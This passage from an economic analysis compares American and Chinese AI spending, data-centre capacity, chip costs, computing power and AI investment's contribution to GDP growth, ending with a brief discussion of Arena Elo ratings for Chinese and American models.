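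The federal total for 2024 is about a third of what Chinese guidance funds invested in AI in an average year over the ten-year period. But American agencies mostly buy research and services and don't expect the money back, while the Chinese funds buy shares. The Chinese figure leaves out research grants and military contracts, so it understates China's public spending on AI. Neither figure includes tax breaks.

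In America, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, with a headline figure of $500 billion. The partners plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion of private money by 2029. As with the Chinese network, only the money paid for buildings and servers this year counts towards this year's spending.

Adding a year of public money to each country's private AI investment in 2025 gives about $292 billion for America and $31–33 billion for China, or roughly 9 to 1. This assumes that the guidance funds still invest at the same rate as in the decade to 2023, and that none of their money is already in Quid's Chinese total. Local governments have been creating fewer funds, and state and private investors often back the same companies, so America's lead on this measure is probably somewhat larger than 9 to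 1.

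## Physical counts: data centres, chips and computing power

Money spent on AI buys data centres and the chips that go in them. China has roughly half as much data centre capacity as America, far more than would be expected from its spending, but only about an eighth as much AI computing power.

### Data centre capacity

Data centre capacity is the electric power that a site can supply to its equipment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). It shows how much equipment the site could run, not how much is installed. At the end of 2025 America had 52 GW and China 28 GW, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Caixin Global took from the Moody's report. Everlyn and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect America to have 56 GW by the end of 2026 and found just over 24 GW in China.

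| Estimate | Date | US (GW) | China (GW) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | Mid-2025 | not given | not given | 60% |
| IEA, in Caixin Global | End of 2025 | 52 | 28 | 54% |
| Everlyn and colleagues | 2026 | 56 | over 24 | 43% |
| IEA forecast, in Caixin Global | 2030 | 100 | 67 | 67% |

China's capacity is growing, so the IEA must be counting some sites that SemiAnalysis leaves out. SemiAnalysis covers about 60 Chinese operators, and the missing sites may belong to smaller operators.

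The IEA expects China's share to rise by 2030, but America's lead would still widen from 24 GW to 33 GW. America may also build faster than the IEA expects. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces* (2026) gives a forecast of 118 GW for America in 2030. The IEA's figure for China would be 57% of that.

Counting data centres instead of their power gives a very different answer. America has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. That implies fewer than 543 in China, but SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 there. Counting buildings also treats a server room the same as a campus that uses as much power as a city.

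### Why estimates for China differ fifteenfold

SemiAnalysis estimates capacity one building at a time. Its worldwide database draws on property records, permits, electricity use, freedom-of-information requests and frequent satellite images, according to the firm's *Datacenter Industry Model*. Software helps the firm measure each site and track construction from the images. For each Chinese facility, the firm estimates how much capacity the owner will deliver each quarter and identifies the tenants.

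Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues blame poor disclosure by ByteDance and the large landlords, and original documents that are mostly in Chinese.

Definitions probably matter just as much. SemiAnalysis's 24 GW covers finished capacity. Adding projects with a completion date brings the total to about 44 GW, and adding those that companies have only announced brings it to 74 GW. The five largest technology companies will occupy only 13.7 GW in China by the end of 2026, based on World Journal's figures for each company.

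A count of AI equipment alone would be far smaller. In January 2026 all the world's leading AI chips needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI, the research group that produced that figure, estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its AI chips alone. Even if the 10 GW covers only the chips, AI would have needed about 20 GW worldwide, a quarter of the 80 GW that America and China had between them. China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its chips may need around 2 GW. One analyst could therefore report China's capacity as 2 GW and another as 74 GW, a 37-fold difference.

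Most of the remaining capacity runs ordinary servers for websites, payments and storage. AI's share of the total is growing. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

### Empty racks

On 16 October 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Ulanqab, a data centre hub in Inner Mongolia, and warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. In late November a commentary in Study Times, published by the Communist Party's training school for officials, applied the warning to computing. It said that some localities had bought chips without properly assessing what customers needed, and that only 71.4% of the country's racks were occupied at the end of June. It also warned that centres without customers could become a financial risk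 for the local state companies that own them. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) describes the commentary.

In July China's economic planning agency cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, and urged developers to match projects to demand. That averages 800 billion yuan a year, not far below Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion for this year's AI infrastructure spending. The estimates therefore probably include private companies' investment.

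Many Chinese data centres were built when landlords rented small amounts of space to many customers. They supply too little power to each rack for AI servers, and converting them is expensive, so empty racks do not show that China has more AI computing than it needs. The problem is getting worse because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027.

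Other centres are too far from customers, many of whom are in the east. Government policy steered construction to western provinces, where solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* lists Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all on the coast, first among the provinces with the most chips.

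Goldman Sachs found that customers were moving into new data centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were in short supply. A Tencent cloud executive told a Shanghai conference in November that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. At the same event Zheng Zheng, who helps to run a Shanghai data centre company, said that the sector has both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Training needs large clusters of chips while much inference needs small ones, and machines that are busy at peak hours are idle at others. Zheng wants the industry to measure how much useful work its chips do, since a customer may reserve a chip without using it.

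Adjusting for vacancy lowers China's data-centre capacity relative to America's, but the ratio stays clearly above the CF40 team's estimate of one quarter. At the 71.4% occupancy rate, SemiAnalysis's 24 GW for China becomes 17 GW, or 31% of America's 56 GW. The same adjustment to the IEA's figures gives 38%. Both percentages assume that every American data centre is full, so the true ratio is higher.

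### What a dollar buys: land, construction and power

Building a data centre costs an average of about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in America, not counting the computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses these figures to compare a 400 MW data centre in each country over three years, with Huawei accelerators in the Chinese one and Nvidia accelerators in the American one.

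| Cost over three years ($bn) | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| Computing hardware | 4.16 | 5.60 |
| Electricity | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Staff | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Total | 6.94 | 10.38 |

Electricity makes up only 5–6% of the total in either country, though it gets much of the public attention. Cheap power matters more for how quickly data centres get built. American developers wait a long time for grid connections, and some are building their own gas-fired power stations, which the IEA says need 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Chinese builders rarely face such delays and routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under 12 months. China's national grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030.

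Cheaper construction explains only part of China's high share of capacity. On the CF40 team's figures, China's AI capex is 19% of America's. If both countries put the same proportion into construction, China could build 32% as many megawatts as America this year, because each megawatt costs 60% as much there. That is still well below the 43–60% in the capacity estimates. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the capacity figures include data centres from many earlier years, when AI had not yet driven American spending so far ahead.

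China looks able to afford the data-centre expansion that the IEA forecasts by 2030. Adding 39 GW at $6 million per megawatt would cost $234 billion, or about $47 billion a year, roughly a third of what Rhodium expects China to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Adding 48 GW in America would cost $480 billion. China would build four-fifths as much new capacity for about half the money, though it would still need chips for the data centres.

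### What domestic chips cost

According to a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report described by World Journal, Chinese accelerators deliver 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, and their capital cost per unit of computing is two to four times as high. A chip with 20% of the efficiency uses five times as much electricity for the same work, so even at two-thirds of the American price per kilowatt-hour, its electricity bill is more than three times as high.

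The weakness of Chinese chips starts with manufacturing. China's most advanced mass-production process, at the chipmaker SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator. It designed one version of this year's Ascend 950 chip to use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume.

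Huawei's better version, the 950DT, can perform 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's B300 can perform 13,500 trillion. Epoch AI assumes the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much computing power from Nvidia, which is within Goldman's range.

The comparison also depends on the task. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, and a dollar buys about the same memory bandwidth from either company. ChinaTalk assumed that memory limits training too. In its comparison, the Chinese data centre achieves about half the computing of the American one at two-thirds of the cost, so each dollar spent on it buys 77% as much computing.

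That result is probably too favourable to China. Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier, and Goldman found that servers with Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips produce only a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, a reduced version for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's prices may also be too low. One reader pointed out that it puts the cost of its American site at $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive usually cites $40–60 billion.

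Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides a rough check. It holds computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, a unit that compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. If the $4.5 million rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced holds Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, an American buyer pays about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, and the Huawei site costs about three times as much for the same computing power.

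The check is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's cost figures for Horinger and another Chinese campus both come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction. The researchers probably multiplied each site's power by a standard cost per megawatt, which would miss any savings from building in China.

### From dollars to computing

These costs make it possible to convert the 19% spending ratio into a ratio of computing power. Suppose an American company spends $1 on AI equipment and, like Alphabet, puts 65 cents into servers and 35 cents into the data centre. The computing power it gets for that dollar is one unit.

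A Chinese company that could buy the same chips at the same price would also spend 65 cents on servers. Its building would cost 60% as much, or 21 cents, for a total of 86 cents per unit.

Servers with domestic chips cost $1.95, assuming they are three times as expensive, the middle of Goldman's range. At 20% of the efficiency, they need five times as much power and therefore five times as much data centre capacity, which costs $1.05. The total is $3.00 per unit.

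If *d* is the share of Chinese spending that goes on domestic chips and the buildings that house them, then:

computing ratio = 19% × [(1 − *d*) / 0.86 + *d* / 3.00]

The table shows the result for different values of *d*. The favourable column uses the best of Goldman's figures for Chinese chips (twice the cost and 30% of the efficiency), and the unfavourable column uses the worst (four times the cost and 10% of the efficiency).

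| Share of spending on domestic chips | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 25% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| 75% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

If China used only imported chips, it would get slightly more computing than its spending suggests, because its buildings are cheaper. That advantage disappears once about a fifth of the money goes on domestic chips.

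The share is already higher than that. Goldman expects domestic companies to supply more than half of the accelerators shipped in China this year, and the research firm TrendForce projected that they would supply about half of the high-end market, according to Tom's Hardware. If half of the chips are Chinese and cost half as much as imported ones, they would account for a third of the money, and the computing ratio would be about 17%. A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore 14–17%.

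The range will fall if China replaces more imports. Foreign chips made up 90% of China's supply in 2021 and less than 60% in 2025, and could fall to 25% over the next five years, according to Morgan Stanley figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If three-quarters of the money went to domestic chips at today's costs, China would get a tenth of America's computing power for a fifth of its spending. Better Chinese chips would help only if they improved faster than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

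Some of the assumptions are uncertain. Goldman's cost multiple may already include buildings, which would raise the middle figure for a 50% share from 14% to 15%. The example also leaves out export controls and the duty on imported Nvidia chips.

Supply is a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. America accounted for 78% of all new AI computing in the first half of the year. If it gets the same share of Nvidia's output, American buyers will receive the equivalent of about 18 million H100s. China would need 2.5 million to reach 14% of that. Huawei can supply only about a third, so the other 1.6 million would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, licensed imports and smugglers. American companies also buy millions of H100-equivalents from other designers such as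 Google. China's share of the computing added this year is therefore probably below 14%, with some of its money going into buildings, deposits and higher prices instead.

### Direct estimates of computing power

Researchers can also compare the two countries by counting chips instead of spending. Epoch AI has used customs records and production data to estimate where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to America and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. By this estimate, China has added about 14% as much computing power as America.

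America's share rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which draws on Epoch AI's data. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year.

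China's share is smaller when computing power is counted by owner. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while five American hyperscalers owned more than 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies therefore owned about 7% as much as the five hyperscalers, excluding smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

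Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million, so the five hyperscalers own about 14 million. Including smuggled chips, China has 13% as much computing power as the hyperscalers, with a range of 10–19%.

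ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest estimate, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of what the five hyperscalers own. The total also includes chips that Chinese companies use through Western cloud providers. Some of these chips belong to the five hyperscalers, so the percentage counts them for both countries. But rented chips matter for what Chinese labs can do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, found that the labs still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware outside China.

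ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating how much computing Chinese users need. Chatbots, video generation, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Allowing for idle time raises that to 431,000, and training adds 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all.

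The close agreement between the two totals is weak evidence, because the second depends heavily on the 20% figure. The author considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible. Using 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

An older estimate from Epoch AI also put China higher, at 20% of America's level. In May 2025, it found, America had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%. The drop to 14% does not prove that China has lost ground, because the newer figure covers chips in general, while the older one covers only clusters that researchers had identified. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because information on the country's computing is limited.

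The counts could miss some Chinese chips because of secrecy, but probably not enough to raise the ratio to one quarter. Chinese companies would need about 3.6 million H100-equivalents to have a quarter of what the five American hyperscalers own. That is a third more than ChinaTalk's count of Chinese companies' chips, which already includes smuggled and rented ones. A quarter of the American total would be higher still, because other American companies also own chips. The gap in computing power is wider than the CF40 team's spending estimate suggests, and the most likely ratio is about one-eighth.

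## National accounts: what AI investment adds to economic growth

The CF40 team also compared how much AI investment adds to economic growth, and saw China much further behind on this measure. According to The Korea Times, rising investment by major American cloud providers will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026, while rising AI capital expenditure by all Chinese companies will add less than 0.4 points to China's.

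The American figure covers a narrower group of companies, so counting all of them would probably raise it.

Even so, the 0.4 points that AI investment would add to China's growth are 31% of the 1.3 points it would add to America's, close to the team's estimate that China's total AI spending is 26% of America's. The difference is much larger when each contribution is measured as a share of the country's growth. The American economy was about 2.3% larger in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, based on output figures from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) and a later upward revision, so 1.3 points would be more than half of its growth. China's economy grew by 4.3% to 5.0% in each of the first three quarters, according to etnet's *《神州數據》2026年1-3月及2025年主要數據一覽*, so 0.4 points would be less than a tenth. The team probably had these shares in mind when it called AI an important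 driver of growth in America and a limited one in China.

### Why the change in spending matters

Growth compares this year's output with last year's, so AI investment adds to it only if companies invest more than they did the year before. The contribution, in percentage points, is:

100 × (rise in AI investment − rise in imports of AI equipment) / previous year's GDP

In a $30 trillion economy with no imports, doubling AI investment from $400 billion to $800 billion would add 1.3 points to growth that year. If companies spent $800 billion again the next year, AI investment would still be a large part of GDP but would add nothing to growth. If they spent $700 billion instead, it would take about 0.3 points off growth, even though they had spent only $400 billion two years earlier.

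### The two cases worked out

Capital Group's forecast has capex by large American technology firms rising from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026. American GDP in 2025 was $30,762 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* (2026). Before subtracting imports, the contribution is:

100 × (791 − 425) / 30,762 = 1.19 points

Later revisions, which appear in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, raise GDP for 2025 to about $30,860 billion and leave the result at 1.19.

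For China, Rhodium expects AI infrastructure capex to rise from about 459 billion to 932 billion yuan, and GDP in 2025 was 140,188 billion yuan:

100 × (932 − 459) / 140,188 = 0.34 points

Both results are slightly below the CF40 team's because the team's spending totals are higher. Its American total of $840 billion would contribute 1.26 points if it grew at the same rate as Capital Group's, and its Chinese capex of $160 billion would contribute 0.39 points if it grew at the same rate as Rhodium's. These figures closely match the team's "nearly 1.3" and "less than 0.4".

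The team therefore probably did not subtract imports, though the newspaper account doesn't describe the method. If half of the extra American spending went on imports, a net contribution of 1.3 points would require investment to rise by about $800 billion in one year. That is hard to believe, because it is almost all of the $840 billion.

The $840 billion probably covers only the large technology firms' capital spending. By the same arithmetic, a contribution of 1.3 points to growth, without subtracting imports, requires spending to rise by about $400 billion, which implies about $440 billion in 2025. That is close to Capital Group's figure of $425 billion for those firms.

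Imports aside, both worked cases overstate the effect on growth because they use current prices, while official growth figures remove price changes. If AI equipment cost 10% more in 2026 than in 2025, the contributions to growth would fall to 0.96 percentage points in America and 0.28 in China.

American capex also includes data centres in other countries, which add to those countries' GDP rather than America's. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year and said only that more than half would go to the United States, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. If a quarter of this year's extra American capex goes abroad, the 1.19 points fall to 0.89.

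Some of the capex, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, adds to GDP but isn't AI investment.

### Why statisticians subtract imports

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians usually estimate it by adding up what people, companies and governments spend, plus exports. That spending includes foreign goods, so they subtract imports. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave an example in ColoradoBiz. If an American shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, American GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

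A server is counted the same way. Suppose a cloud company pays $100,000 for one assembled in Mexico and $5,000 to an American firm to install it. Investment rises by $105,000 and imports by $100,000, so GDP rises by $5,000. The import cancels out in the accounts because the server was made abroad, and it does not make the economy smaller.

America imports much of this hardware. Nvidia designs its chips there, but factories in Asia make most of them, and many servers are also assembled abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues found that server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

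The imports are likely to stay high while the boom lasts. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) compares the boom to earlier periods when each generation of equipment was much cheaper and more powerful than the last. Companies had to keep buying to get the benefit, and America's current account, which is mostly its trade balance, worsened persistently.

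But subtracting the full import bill may go slightly too far. The price of a server from Mexico includes Nvidia's profit on a chip designed in California. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may miss some of this American income if companies don't record it as an export of services.

### American estimates

Subtracting imports makes a large difference. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from the same kind of investment, which reduced its contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.

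They put AI investment's average contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months. Their rounded quarterly figures suggest about 15%, since the contributions total 1.1 points and the growth rates total 7.5. Consumer spending added far more than AI investment in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 points.

These figures are annualized, so they show what growth would be if one quarter's change continued for a year. A contribution of 0.6 points in one quarter means AI investment raised output by only about 0.15% that quarter. The CF40 team's figures cover a whole year, so a single quarter's figure is not a good comparison.

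In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the St. Louis Fed count a broader set of investments: hardware, software, data centres, and research and development. They found that AI-related categories contributed significantly to growth in the first nine months of 2025, and they compare the boom with that of the late 1990s. The official research category should capture some of the cost of training models, but it also covers work such as drug development.

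In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts, reduced to allow for goods that consumers buy. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports subtracted 0.45 points and the net contribution was 0.73, about a third of that quarter's growth as then estimated.

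Imports therefore offset about 80% of the contribution in one quarter, less than 40% in the next, and 55% over both quarters together.

The estimates also change when the official data are revised. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives an earlier estimate of 0.63 percentage points for the first quarter of 2026, made when the official growth rate for that quarter was 1.6%. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) now puts that rate at 2.5%.

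Measuring growth over a full year smooths out some of these swings. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. The broadest category of investment, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers, accounted for 50% of growth. Computers and software alone accounted for 44%, or 36% after subtracting net technology imports. Knightley settled on about a third because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI.

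Official estimates at the time put growth over that year at about 2.1%, so Knightley's three percentages equal roughly 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points of growth. Subtracting imports lowers AI investment's contribution much less in these figures than in the Federal Reserve economists' figures. Knightley adjusted imports for the sharp rise in chip prices, which reduces the import growth to be subtracted.

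Several other forecasters give a single number and explain their method in less detail. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points. Huxiu reports that Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, puts it at about 0.8 points for the same year, or nearly 40% of growth. An October commentary in Lianhe Zaobao cites a JPMorgan figure of 0.5 points over the past year, a fifth of growth.

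### The third quarter of 2026

Analysts at the firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant. Chips, computers, parts and telecoms equipment made up 28% of all imports. Kommersant attributes the surge to companies buying early to avoid a 15% duty, due on 4 December, on polysilicon products such as solar panels, which can power data centres.

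The 1.5 points don't include what imported AI equipment adds to investment and inventories, so they are not enough to support Kommersant's conclusion that AI investment was holding back American growth. A company that imports a server either installs it, which counts as investment, or stores it, which adds to inventories. In the first official estimate for the quarter, business investment added 1.8 points to growth and inventories added 1.6, while net exports subtracted 3.3. Imported AI equipment contributed to all three figures, and its effects largely cancelled out.

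Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the later revision raised growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because business investment in AI and software was stronger than first thought. In the revised figures, imports of all kinds subtracted about 2.6 points from growth, according to 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. If Euler is right, AI equipment accounted for more than half of that subtraction.

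The 1.5 points and the CF40 team's 1.3 aren't directly comparable, because one is an annualized rate for an unusual quarter and the other covers a whole year. Subtracting 1.5 from 1.3 would suggest that AI investment reduced growth, but its net effect in the third quarter was probably positive, since American workers wrote much of the software and put up the buildings.

### Services and share prices

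AI can also add to growth without any new investment. When a consumer pays for a chatbot or a foreign company rents an American data centre, the sale counts towards GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a new AI data centre running at full capacity could earn back its cost in about a year at current prices. They expect sales from the new data centres to add about as much to GDP as building them did. The CF40 team's growth figures exclude these sales because they cover only investment.

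Direct sales to consumers are still small. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month.

Rising technology shares have a larger effect. Knightley estimates that by making households richer, they lead Americans to spend an extra $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This figure should not be added to the contributions to growth, because Knightley spreads the extra spending evenly over the quarters since late 2022. A steady amount of extra spending raises the level of GDP but adds to growth only in the first quarter.

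### Chinese investment and exports

Lu Zhe, chief economist at Soochow Securities, estimated in June that AI would add 0.3–0.5 percentage points to China's economic growth in both 2025 and 2026 (Yicai, *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth*, 2026). The range comes from two methods. The first follows American practice by combining AI investment with AI-related imports, and gives about 0.3 points in each year. The second traces AI's effects through the industries that supply and use it, and gives about 0.4 points for 2025 and 0.4–0.5 for 2026. The second method's figures also include exports and spillovers to other industries, so they measure more than investment.

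The 0.3 is close to the 0.34 in the worked case, but the two probably don't count the same spending. Lu Zhe cites capex growth of only 9.3% in 2025 and 11.1% in the first quarter of 2026 at listed companies in AI-related industries. Rhodium expects AI infrastructure capex to double this year, so Lu Zhe's group of companies must be much wider.

Subtracting imports from Rhodium's figures lowers the contribution to growth from 0.34 to 0.20 percentage points, if imports make up about 40% of the spending. That share assumes that about 65% of the money goes on servers and that foreign chips account for somewhat under two-thirds of server spending. It is a rough guess, and it could rise or fall quickly as trade rules change.

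Exports have helped China more. AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to growth before adjusting for prices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 0.4 in all of 2025, according to CTech's *The AI boom is giving China’s economy a powerful new boost*. Lu Zhe's figures give a similar result. These exports rose 37% to 1.5 trillion yuan in the same four months, an increase of about 405 billion yuan, or 0.9% of GDP in the same months of 2025.

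However, these are gross exports, and Chinese factories import many of the parts. Judging by etnet's figures, China's total exports rose by about $590 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its imports rose by about $525 billion, so the trade surplus grew by only about $67 billion. AI exports must have added less to growth than the gross figure suggests, though trade data for all goods can't show how much less.

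Part of this growth comes from American spending. According to CTech, roughly a quarter of American AI investment goes to foreign companies, mainly in Asia. Some of these companies are Chinese, so imports that statisticians subtract from American GDP can count as exports in China's GDP.

AI looks far more important to China than the CF40 team's figure suggests when exports are included. In *AI now a key driver of growth*, Shearing (2026), chief economist at the research firm Capital Economics, attributes more than half of China's growth between the first and second quarters directly or indirectly to AI, along with about a third of American growth over the past year. Shearing based the Chinese estimate on industries' output rather than investment, and warns that it is hard to be precise. The Chinese share covers a single weak quarter, so it can't be compared directly with the American one.

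AI investment is still too small to make up for the weakness in the rest of China's investment. Urban fixed-asset investment, which includes factories, roads and property, fell 7.2%, or about 2.6 trillion yuan, in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than five times the 473 billion yuan increase in AI capex that Rhodium expects over the full year. Lu Ting also thinks AI cannot offset the decline in property.

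### A fair comparison

The table brings the estimates together. Figures for single quarters are annualized.

| Source | Country | Period | Points added to growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF40 team, in The Korea Times | US | 2026 | nearly 1.3 | Probably not |
| Worked case | US | 2026 | 1.19 | No |
| Lu Ting, in Huxiu | US | 2025 | 0.8 | Not stated |
| Morningstar | US | 2025 | 0.4 | Not stated |
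| JPMorgan, in Lianhe Zaobao | US | Past year | 0.5 | Not stated |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | US | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | US | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | US | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Knightley | US | Year to second quarter of 2026 | about 0.8 | Yes |
| CF40 team, in The Korea Times | China | 2026 | under 0.4 | Probably not |
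| Worked case | China | 2026 | 0.34 | No |
| Worked case, 40% imported | China | 2026 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Lu Zhe, American method, in Yicai | China | 2026 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Lu Zhe, industry method, in Yicai | China | 2026 | 0.4–0.5 | Includes exports and spillovers |

A fair comparison covers all companies in both countries and subtracts imports from both. Lu Zhe's estimate of 0.3 percentage points for China is the closest match for the American estimates of 0.5–0.8 points over the past year. On these figures, AI investment adds about 40–60% as much to growth in China as in America, or 25–40% with the lower Chinese estimate of 0.20 points. Around two-fifths is a reasonable middle estimate, somewhat higher than the CF40 team's figures imply.

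The team's 1.3 for America can't fairly be compared with Lu Zhe's 0.5 for China, because only the Chinese number includes exports and spillovers. It would also be unfair to compare an American figure after subtracting imports with a Chinese figure before subtracting them.

Even the fair ratio overstates China's extra investment relative to America's in dollars. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, China's GDP is about two-thirds of America's, so each extra dollar of investment adds about one and a half times as much to growth in China as in America. In the worked cases, China's extra capex is $71 billion, or 19% of America's $366 billion, but its contribution to growth is 28% of America's.

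China's contribution to growth from AI investment may rise relative to America's in 2027, even if the gap in dollars spent widens. If the large American firms raise their capex from $791 billion to the $1 trillion that Moody's and Fitzgerald expect, their contribution to growth, before subtracting imports, will fall to about 0.64 percentage points, just over half of this year's. If Chinese capex rises from this year's $139 billion to the $193 billion that Rhodium forecasts, it would add about 0.24 points, or 38% of the American figure. But if it stays at $139 billion for lack of chips, it will add nothing to growth.

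## Model tests and market studies: why Chinese models come close on less money

China has roughly an eighth of America's AI computing power, but its best models score only slightly below America's best on popular tests. In March 2026 ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 was 2.7% behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the Stanford HAI figures in Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026).

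The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players also use. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that users will prefer model A to model B:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

The gap in March was 39 points, so users would choose the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, so they would have chosen the American model at least 85% of the time.

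The 2.7% gap means little because Elo ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6% with the same votes.

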